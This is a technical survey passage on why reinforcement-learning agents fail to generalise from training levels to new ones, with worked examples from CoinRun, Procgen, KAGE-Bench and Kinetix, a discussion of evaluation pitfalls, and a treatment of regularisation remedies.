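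Something other than reward then determines which rule the agent learns. It may be the network's architecture, its initial parameters or the training algorithm, whose combined tendencies researchers call inductive biases. These biases can have a large effect. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a range of image-processing networks on 100 levels of CoinRun. Thirteen of the networks reached the maximum score of 10 in training but scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on new levels.

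Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour whichever rule is easier to learn. A rule may be easier to learn because it relies on simpler features, or because its goal occurs more often than the reward. They suggest that this difference in frequency is one reason why the agent in their keys-and-chests game learned to collect keys, although only chests earned reward. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Their explanation is still a conjecture, because they did not test whether changing a feature's simplicity or a reward's frequency changed the learned rule. Their agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which shows a bias towards colour but does not show that the bias arose because colour was simpler.

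An agent can learn a shortcut even when it earns slightly less reward than the intended rule. In the cheese maze, agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was only near it, apparently because the extra reward for seeking the cheese was too small to overcome the bias.

### Features that change from level to level

Song and colleagues studied one kind of misleading feature in isolation. They kept the states, actions, rewards and transitions the same in every level and changed only what the agent observes:

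φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the parts of the picture that mean the same thing in every level, such as the player's character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the parts whose relation to the state differs between levels, such as the background, and h combines the two into one observation. Observational overfitting occurs when the agent relies on the parts produced by g_θ.

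For example, suppose the state is a single number s and the correct action is 2s. The agent observes x = s and y = θs, where θ is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. If θ is 1 in the only training level, x and y are always equal, so the rules 2x, 2y and x + y all give the correct action. In a level where θ is −1, 2x is still correct, but x + y gives 0 and 2y gives −2s. Any rule of the form 2αx + 2(1 − α)y is perfect in training, but only α = 1 works in both kinds of level.

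Song and colleagues analysed the same structure in a standard control problem with linear dynamics, usually with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 level-specific ones. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters) cannot remove the level-specific part of the policy when it starts from random parameters, so a generalisation gap must remain. In the full problem, the measured gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap. A stack of linear layers can represent no more policies than a single layer, so the extra layers changed only which of the equally good solutions gradient descent found.

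The game *Sonic the Hedgehog* provides a natural example. Agents were trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving right. Importance maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and other background objects. Because the game is deterministic, an agent that plays a level the same way each time reaches the same place at the same moment, so the timer indicates its position. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which contains the timer, could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

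The researchers then trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. The improvement suggests that seeing the timer during training had lowered these scores somewhat. But they were still far below 5,000, so either the unseen levels are harder or the agents depended on much else besides the timer.

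### Recognising the level

An agent that can identify the level it is in does not need a general rule, because it can repeat the actions that worked there before. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) describes a training level as an "instance", a fixed function from action sequences to states, observations and rewards. The same actions in the same instance therefore always produce the same result, even if the game that generated the instance involves chance.

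Suppose a monster waits behind a certain kind of door in half of a game's levels and is never there in the rest. A player who knows only the rules of the game should open the door carefully. An agent that recognises the level from its wallpaper can rush through when the monster is absent, and so earn more in training than the careful player. Bertran and colleagues prove more generally that a policy using only what the history reveals about the current state may be suboptimal on a finite set of levels, and that the best policy for those levels may be suboptimal in the game as a whole.

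An agent can also identify a level by its layout, so hiding the wallpaper would not solve the problem. For instance, only one training level may have two enemies before the first platform. An agent that sees only part of the game needs to remember past observations to work out its current state, and this memory also helps it work out which level it is in.

Bertran and colleagues also derive a limit on the resulting gap:

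expected gap ≤ √(2C² × I(levels; policy) / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, C is the width of the range of possible returns, and I(levels; policy) is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the mutual information stays constant, quadrupling the number of levels halves the limit. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a policy that contains a lot of information about its training levels may still generalise well.

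Their experiments in CoinRun fit this account. An agent trained on 500 levels scored higher on those levels than an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels (9.74 against 9.14), but much lower on new ones (7.47 against 9.05).

The agent trained on 500 levels also reached the coin faster. In successful episodes, the agent with unlimited levels took an average of 4.65 frames longer on those 500 levels, but only 1.51 frames longer on new levels. Episodes lasted about 45 to 50 frames. Bertran and colleagues compare the faster agent to a speed-runner, a player who knows a level so well that they can leap without checking for hazards where they land. The time differences varied widely, so they are weaker evidence than the scores.

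Larger networks do not always memorise more. Song and colleagues tested three networks on observations that contained only the level-specific part, g_θ, which left the agent nothing general to learn. The smallest network, with about 600,000 parameters, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A slightly larger one could memorise two levels but not five, and the largest, with about 823,000 parameters, could not memorise even two. The largest network also generalised best of the three in CoinRun. Song and colleagues contrast this with earlier maze experiments, in which larger networks memorised more, so the effect seems to depend on the architecture and the task.

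### Predicting how much reward is left

PPO and many other algorithms use a critic's prediction of future return to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic and the policy often share most of their network's layers, which saves computation. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that sharing layers encourages overfitting, because predicting the return accurately can require details of the level that are irrelevant to choosing an action.

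They give the example of two levels of *Ninja*, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. The opening scenes are equivalent except for their colours, and the correct action in both is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount of 0.99 the opening scene is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 in the long one. Nothing in the scene shows how long the level is, so the critic can predict both values only by using something like the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. If the critic and policy share layers, this information is also available to the policy, which may come to depend on it.

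Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but were less accurate at predicting returns. Their theory predicts this, but the number of levels could affect scores and prediction accuracy independently.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. The researchers gave the policy and the critic separate networks, then trained the policy's network to predict either the return or the advantage as an additional task. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and it depends less on the length of the level than the return does. On the four games they tested, agents that predicted the return did worse on new levels than agents that predicted the advantage. They also did worse on the training levels, so some of the difference may reflect slower learning in general.

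Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much information a network's internal features contain about which Procgen level the agent is in. When they gave PPO's policy and critic separate networks, the policy's features contained 20% less of this information than the shared network's, and the critic's contained 35% more. They explain the difference with an imaginary inspector on an assembly line. The inspector only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject in order to act correctly, but predicting the total reward also requires knowing how many parts are left, which differs between levels.

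One result seems to contradict this explanation. Some algorithms regularly train the policy's network to predict returns, and they generalise better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues resolve the conflict by dividing the information that features Z contain about return V into two parts, where L is the identity of the level:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

The term I(Z; V | L) measures how much the features reveal about return once the level is known, for example that being near the goal is valuable. The part in brackets is specific to individual levels. The successful algorithms make their predictions on large batches of varied experience, which favours information that holds across levels. Predicting return is therefore harmful mainly when it teaches the network to tell levels apart.

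Giving the policy and critic separate networks does not isolate the policy completely, because the critic still influences which actions training reinforces. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate policy network contained 37% more information about return than a shared one, although it was not trained to predict return. Their measurements suggest that the critic had led the policy to collect experience with more of this information.

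### Skilled agents see fewer states

An agent's experience becomes narrower as its policy improves, which does no harm in a single task. *Explore-Go* (2024) points out that a policy gets the maximum return if it acts optimally in the states an optimal policy visits, and that learning about other states would be wasted effort. But a new level may start in one of those other states or lead the agent into one.

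Narrow experience can also create a misleading correlation that the environment as a whole does not contain. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a cross-shaped world in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different tip of the cross. Suppose the level that starts at the northern tip is red. The best first move is south. The agent could also move to the eastern tip of that level, where the background is still red but the best move is west. A skilled agent never goes there, so it sees only four situations, in which the colour predicts the best move perfectly.

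PPO agents learned all four levels but failed when the background colour was new. Agents that trained from every position they could reach did much better, because each colour occurred with every correct move.

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) found that narrow experience can cause failure even without a neural network. Their agents moved on a five-by-five grid and kept a table of the estimated value of each action in each cell. In training, the agent started in one corner and the goal was in a neighbouring corner, four moves away. In the test, the agent started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

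The agents explored in one of two ways. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, t is the number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Both kinds of agent quickly learned the best training route. From the new corner, the UCB agents reliably took the best route too, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied more from run to run. A table has no features to misuse, so the ε-greedy agents had not learned a shortcut. They had simply not learned enough about the cells away from their usual route.

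*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents generalise better when they explore more widely and train on more varied past experience. This was true even for new tasks whose states the agents could not have reached in training.

However, visiting more states is not always enough. In a grid world of four rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small fraction of random moves to the training data of DQN agents. Training scores hardly changed and test scores improved slightly, but the agents' value estimates became less accurate. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state, and after a random move the next state is often one it has had little training on. In the same world, Weltevrede and colleagues' own exploration method covered fewer of the possible states and actions than another method, but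 its value estimates were more accurate and it generalised better. Most of these experiments are small and require the agent to reach a particular place, so they are better evidence that narrow experience can cause failures than of how much it matters in other settings.

### Errors in the simulator

All of these problems could occur in a perfect simulator. Real simulators also contain errors, and optimisation tends to favour policies that benefit from them. For example, 100 policies might each earn a return of 50 in reality, while the simulator's estimate for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the policy that looks best will appear to earn about 62.5, although it is no better than the others. The overestimate grows with the number of policies.

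Training reinforces whatever earns simulated reward, including behaviour that would be impossible in reality. For example, if a physics engine checks for collisions too rarely, a fast robot may pass through a thin wall, and training will reinforce that route if it is the shortest. Adding more levels that use the same physics engine would not help, because they would all contain the same error.

The argument shows that simulated scores will tend to be too high, but not by how much. Lu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained Pong policies inside faulty world models, and the policies played badly in the real game. The policies may have exploited the models' errors, or they may just have learned from misleading experience. To show exploitation, an experimenter would have to identify a behaviour that gets more reward in the simulator than in the real system because of a particular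 error.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe a problem that remains even if the simulator is accurate and the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. After training on a limited number of levels, an agent cannot be sure how the environment works in others, because its experience is consistent with many different MDPs.

For the robot zookeeper, each of these MDPs corresponds to a different way of reading maps. All of these readings give the right location on the training maps, but they give different locations on some new ones. A new map identifies the otters' enclosure, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But the robot does not know which reading is right, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it. The robot can find the otters by looking through the windows, whichever reading is right.

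Ghosh and colleagues turn this uncertainty into a decision problem of its own, the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Let P(M) be a prior probability distribution over possible environments, and let D be the evidence from the training contexts. Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution P(M | D), the probability of each environment given that evidence. An episode then works as follows:

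1. Chance selects an environment M from P(M | D), and M stays the same for the whole episode.
2. The agent observes the state sₜ at each step, but never observes M.
3. The environment M determines the next state and the reward.

The full state of this problem is the pair (M, sₜ), of which the agent sees only sₜ. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the real environment comes from the prior P(M), then

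J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

where J is the expected return of policy π. The left side is its return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time, given the training evidence. They are equal because both average the same returns over the same posterior. It follows that the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best available policy for the test.

Every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and ignores the past, whereas the best policy for a POMDP generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random. Standard algorithms treat the training levels as an ordinary MDP, so they do not encourage the agent to use memory or act at random.

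The result does not provide a practical training method by itself, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large game and the prior may be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, approximates the posterior with several policies trained on different samples of the levels.

### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong one, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again, up to 20 guesses per episode. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. Two variants performed the same in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random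 after its first error, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence without repeating any.

We can calculate the difference in a simplified version of the game, using illustrative figures rather than the paper's results. Suppose there are ten labels, the discount is 0.9, episodes have no time limit, and the first guess is right for 85% of new pictures. The strategies differ only on the other 15%.

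- **Repeating the first guess** costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Averaged over all new pictures, this is 0.15 × 10 = 1.50.
- **Guessing at random after an error** means choosing among all ten labels each time, including those that have failed. Let W be the expected cost from the second guess onwards. That guess is wrong nine times in ten, so W = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9W), which gives W ≈ 4.74. Including the first error, the cost is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 5.26, or 0.79 averaged over all new pictures.
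- **Eliminating labels in random order** leaves nine candidates after the first error. The total number of wrong guesses, m, is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9. The cost of m wrong guesses is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ), which averages 3.87, or 0.58 over all new pictures.

| Strategy after an error | Return if the first guess is wrong | Average return on new pictures | Return on memorised training pictures |
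|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the guess | −10 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Guess at random | −5.26 | −0.79 | 0 |
| Eliminate labels | −3.87 | −0.58 | 0 |

All three strategies score 0 on memorised pictures because the first guess is always right, so learning elimination does not increase training return. Unlike the failure in CoinRun, this one involves no misleading feature, and the new pictures are of the same kind as the old ones. The strategies differ only in what the agent does after a wrong guess, so they would be identical if it had only one guess per picture, as in ordinary image classification.

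An agent without memory cannot rule out labels it has already tried. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without discounting, such an agent should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. If the most likely label has an 85% chance and the other nine share the remaining 15% equally, the agent should choose the most likely label only 44% of the time. If the agent is certain of the label, as with a picture it has memorised, it should always choose that label.

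The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is. Some training methods encourage randomness in every state, regardless of uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues construct environments in which any policy with some randomness in every state does almost as badly as one that chooses all its actions purely at random.

### When ordinary training is enough

With enough training contexts, the optimal policy from ordinary training can still generalise. If a single policy is optimal in every environment that fits the evidence, the agent does not need to know which one is real. The zookeeper can learn to read new maps so reliably that following the map is better than looking through windows. Bertran and colleagues similarly conclude that the combined dynamics of the training levels become indistinguishable from those of the whole game as the number of levels grows, so recognising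 individual levels no longer helps.

The guessing game shows the same effect. If more training pictures raised the accuracy of the first guess from 85% to 99%, the three strategies' average penalties would fall to about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04. Elimination would still be best, but the choice of strategy would matter much less.

The number of contexts an agent needs also depends on how much reward a mistake loses. Ghosh and colleagues describe two possible environments in which the same action has opposite effects. To put numbers on their example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the agent is in the environment where the action earns 1 point per step, and a 1% chance that it is in the one where the action loses 200. Always taking the action is then the optimal policy with 99% probability, but its expected return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 points per step, while doing nothing would earn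 0.

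## How is generalisation measured, and how large is the gap?

An agent's score in the game it trained on, long the standard measure on Atari, cannot show whether the agent has overfitted, meaning that it has learned to play the training levels but not the game in general. Telling an agent that has memorised a route from one that can play the game requires testing on levels the agent has never seen.

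One response was to make memorising harder, for example with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action so that a fixed list of moves no longer works. But *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) cites maze experiments in which sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent overfitting. An agent can learn to recover from a repeated action and still be unable to solve mazes it didn't train in.

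Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, imitated the Atari setup in 16 games of their own. Their agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, advancing after each success and returning to the first level after a failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

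### CoinRun: how many levels are enough?

The 2018 CoinRun experiment measured how the gap depends on the number of training levels. A program generates each level of the game from one of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) seeds.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers scored each one over 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared two image-processing networks, a small one from early Atari research and a deeper one introduced with the IMPALA algorithm. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

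| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
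| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network's gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels and below one point at 8,000, while the small network still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000. Between 100 and 8,000 levels, the small network's gap shrank by 28 points, but more than 10 of those came from a lower score on the training levels rather than a higher score on new ones.

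Other games needed more levels. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only the cells around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% and 87%, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes.

### Procgen

Procgen extended this approach to 16 games, including CoinRun, several other platform games, shooting games and mazes. In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions, so researchers can run one algorithm on all 16 without changes. The seed determines a level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear.

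The protocol of 200 training levels and 25 million steps is for the easy version of the games. For the hard version, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels and normally train for 200 million steps. The standard test does not exclude the few levels used in training, but some later researchers keep training and test levels separate. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses seeds 0 to 199 for training and seeds 200 and above for testing.

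Points mean different things in different games, so researchers usually convert each return R to a common scale before averaging:

normalised return = (R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the highest achievable return or an estimate of it. R_min is the return of a policy trained with the image blanked out. In the easy version of Heist, in which the player collects keys to reach a gem, R_min is 3.5 and R_max is 10, so an average return of 6.75 becomes 0.5. A score of 0 therefore matches a policy trained without visual input, which is often better than random play. In easy CoinRun, such a policy earns 5 out of 10. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play in the same game at 3.28, or −0.34 on the normalised scale.

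Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of the hard games. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games the training score also rose once the set was large enough, although the agent had more levels to master in the same number of steps. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. The researchers attribute the rise to the varied set working as a curriculum, because skills learned on some levels help with others.

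### What a split by seed misses

Levels with new seeds come from the same generator as the training levels, so anything the generator always does is true of both sets. In CoinRun, it always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right rather than seek the coin can have a gap of zero.

Training on more levels does not prevent this kind of failure. The agents that ran past misplaced coins had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network needed to close its generalisation gap in the experiment above. HackAtari's changes to Atari games expose similar failures because they break regularities that always hold in ordinary play.

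The gap can also fail to show that an agent relies on a regularity the generator occasionally breaks. Suppose one CoinRun level in fifty has its coin in an unusual place, and an agent that runs right always fails those levels. It loses 2% of the reward in both training and testing, so the gap is still zero, and the loss is easy to attribute to ordinary errors.

Kirk and colleagues argue against benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, because a new seed changes the layout, colours and enemies at once, and an experimenter cannot tell which change caused a failure. They recommend combining generated levels with settings that the experimenter controls.

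Levels designed by people provide another check, since they do not come from the generator. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports results on hand-designed levels of *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents trained on randomly generated levels solved none of the 12 levels in one of its tables, while agents trained with ACCEL, a method that selects and edits levels during training, solved 11 at least some of the time. The agents that solved none may have learned to solve random levels but failed to transfer that skill, or they may never have learned to play.

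### Changing one factor at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform game with 93 adjustable settings and 34 pairs of training and test versions. The two versions in a pair differ in one aspect of the picture but have the same physics and rewards, so if an agent does worse in the test version, the changed picture must be the cause. The researchers trained ten PPO agents on each pair and recorded how often they got far enough through the level to count as a success.

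| What changes in the picture | Success in training version | Success in test version |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness, hue or noise | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% |

Each row's average combines very different results. Agents trained against a black background lost 99% of their success rate when the background was purple, lime or indigo, while agents trained with red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% in the same test. Because the researchers picked the pairs to include both mild and severe failures, the averages do not estimate how well an agent would cope with a typical change in scenery.

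The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Under the filters, agents travelled only 12% less far than before, but their success rate fell by 87%. They succeeded less often than a policy that always holds down "right" and "jump", which succeeds 59% of the time whatever is on screen. That policy's return is very poor, however, because jumping reduces reward.

The same method works for an environment's physics. Cobbe and colleagues describe a 2018 benchmark by Packer and colleagues that lets researchers vary internal parameters of six classic environments. Training an agent in one range of values and testing it in another shows separately how well it interpolates and extrapolates.

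### New tasks and new rules

Other benchmarks change the agent's task. XLand, from Google DeepMind, is a large family of tasks in a simulated 3D world, and XLand-MiniGrid is a faster, open-source version on a grid. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each XLand-MiniGrid task combines a goal, such as holding a certain object, with rules by which one object turns into another. The agent isn't told the goal or the rules, sees only a small area in front of it, and gets a single reward at the end if it meets the goal, so it has to experiment to find out how its world works. Researchers can withhold particular rules from training. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes tests of this kind for AdA, a DeepMind agent, with separate results for familiar and unfamiliar dynamics.

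*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tests generalisation across two-dimensional physics tasks. Its levels consist of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. A level can contain a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. Agents trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels and were then tested on 74 levels designed by people. They solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. On the large levels they improved slowly and unevenly, partly because more of the random levels at that size seem to be impossible, so the agents learn nothing from them.

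The score of an agent trained on a single level normally gives an estimate of the best achievable return on that level, but sometimes it is too low to be useful. In one of the large levels, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained on this level alone for a billion steps never reached the target, while a general agent that had never seen it succeeded about 5% of the time. Matthews and colleagues note that such cases were rare, occurring in 2 of the 74 levels.

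Crafting games add long sequences of steps that depend on earlier ones. *PACE* (2026) tests zero-shot transfer in Craftax, which has several floors, many kinds of enemy, and goals that take a long time to reach.

KAGE-Bench lets researchers trace a failure to a single visual factor, but only in one simple game. A hand-designed Kinetix level tests a much broader ability, but it differs from the training levels in so many ways that it is hard to tell why an agent failed.

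### How evaluations go wrong

**Choosing on the test levels.** Researchers who try many settings and keep the one with the best test score are partly selecting for luck. With 20 equally good settings and a standard error of 0.03 in each score, the winner will on average appear almost 0.06 better than it is. A third set of levels, used only for these choices, avoids the problem, and in a procedurally generated game it requires only new seeds. KAGE-Bench uses the highest test score that each agent reached at any point in training, because Cherepanov and colleagues wanted to find the best transfer their method could achieve. Someone who must stop training without seeing test scores should expect a lower score.

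Comparisons based on too few training runs can be unreliable, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different agents and the choice of test levels adds more noise. Keshari compared two networks on *Heist*, with six training runs for each. Testing the same trained agents on three random draws of levels gave p-values between 0.028 and 0.27 for the difference in their held-out returns, so a test on only one draw could have found a significant difference or none. In two other games, six runs were too few to establish that the agents beat random play, even though all six scored above it.

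**Reporting the gap without the test score.** Keshari's results for two Procgen games show a poor agent with a small gap. In *Miner*, the player digs for diamonds and avoids falling boulders.

| Game and policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Random play, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miner*, actions sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| *Miner*, most probable action | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
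| *Heist*, actions sampled, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| *Heist*, actions sampled, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |

The policy with the smallest gap in the table is also the worst, scoring below random play. The first and third rows have almost the same gap, but the *Miner* agents score five times as much as a random player and the *Heist* agents no better than one. A gap can also widen without agents doing much worse on new levels. In the last two rows, the *Heist* gap more than doubled because the agents improved on their training levels, while their score on new levels hardly changed. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the extra steps may not be the only reason. Keshari recommends publishing the score of random play on both sets of levels, which takes minutes to measure.

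**Leaving the action rule unstated.** The two *Miner* rows come from the same trained networks. A policy gives each action a probability, and a tester can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Always taking the most probable action may leave the agent repeating a movement that fails, like the agent that repeated its wrong guess in the clothing game. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the cause. In *FruitBot*, always taking the most probable action worked better, so there is no standard correction. Of the twelve published Procgen codebases that Keshari examined, eleven test on held-out levels, and in nine of those the test code doesn't explicitly set the action rule. Six also average test scores over episodes run while the policy was still changing, so the result doesn't describe any single agent.

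If hundreds of researchers compare methods on the same public test levels and publish those that score well, the published methods will gradually come to suit those levels, even if nobody trains on them. Generating levels from new seeds solves this for individual Procgen levels, but not for the 16 games, whose generators have been the same since 2019. The 74 Kinetix levels are more exposed to this problem because they are both public and fixed.

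Some papers still report scores only on the training levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and reports their final scores on those same levels. This is a reasonable way to study how fast agents learn, but it means that not all Procgen scores measure generalisation.

### The gap in recent results

On the standard easy version of Procgen, agents that start from random parameters still do much better on their 200 training levels than on new ones. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, drew the games in more detail without changing their rules. Their best agents used 112-by-112-pixel images and a network that averages each final feature map into a single number. These agents scored 0.674 on new levels and about 0.9 on the training levels, a gap of 0.23. The usual network reached 0.527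 at best. These scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of results.

That result does not clearly improve on work from 2024. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, had already reached 0.70 by the same measure, with a different learning algorithm and a network that sees the last 16 frames. Their ordinary mean was lower, at 0.64, because the interquartile mean leaves out the games in which the agents did worst. The comparison is only approximate because Jesson and Jiang averaged test scores from the end of training, whereas Trumpp and colleagues tested each policy on 2,500 newly sampled levels. Trumpp and colleagues also kept the standard PPO algorithm, so combining their changes with those of others might improve scores further.

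Part of the shortfall on Procgen arises because agents can't see the game clearly. Sharper images helped most in games with small moving objects, such as *Dodgeball* and *StarPilot*, and helped little in *CoinRun*, where the obstacles were already easy to see. *Maze* and *Heist* also improved. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls these two the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and notes that for a long time new methods scored only slightly better than a random walk.

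Kinetix can generate a new level for every episode, so the number of levels is no longer the limit. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that agents with the usual settings stopped improving after fewer than 10 billion steps. Agents trained with more than a million copies of the environment running at once kept improving up to a trillion steps. Their scores rose steadily on randomly generated levels and showed a similar but much noisier trend on the hand-designed levels.

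## Which training methods narrow the gap between simulated levels?

CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to close their generalisation gap. Researchers with only a few hundred can still try to narrow it by changing how the agent learns from those levels and, if they control the level generator, which levels it trains on.

### Weight penalties, noise and altered images

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tried several standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning. Without any of these remedies, the agents completed 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones.

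An L2 penalty discourages large weights in the network by adding a term to the training loss:

total loss = PPO loss + w × (sum of the squared weights)

Cobbe and colleagues tested L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, so a feature that helps in only a few levels may not be worth the weights it needs. The best value of the penalty coefficient, w, was 10⁻⁴. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the policy cannot depend on any single feature. A dropout rate of 10% worked best. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch. For image augmentation, they covered random rectangles of each image with random colours, which makes scenery a less reliable cue.

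Data augmentation, batch normalisation, an L2 penalty and dropout all improved performance on new levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the first three worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same cause of the gap.

Randomness in the agent's actions helped more. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading out its action probabilities. Both probably work by taking the agent off its usual route, so that it can't rely on a memorised list of moves. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others, so the comparison is not exact. The benefit also depends on the game, since random actions often failed to prevent overfitting in earlier maze experiments.

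Augmentation mainly helps with observational overfitting, such as reliance on scenery. It helps much less when an agent recognises levels by their layout. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a version of Procgen's *Maze* in which the walls and the goal are invisible. The picture contains almost no misleading detail, but an agent with a memory can work out which maze it is in from the moves that fail, then follow the route it has memorised. An agent trained on 128 of these mazes solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy in new ones.

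### Separate networks for the policy and the critic

IDAAC (invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic) addresses the overfitting that can arise when a policy and critic share a network, as in the *Ninja* example.

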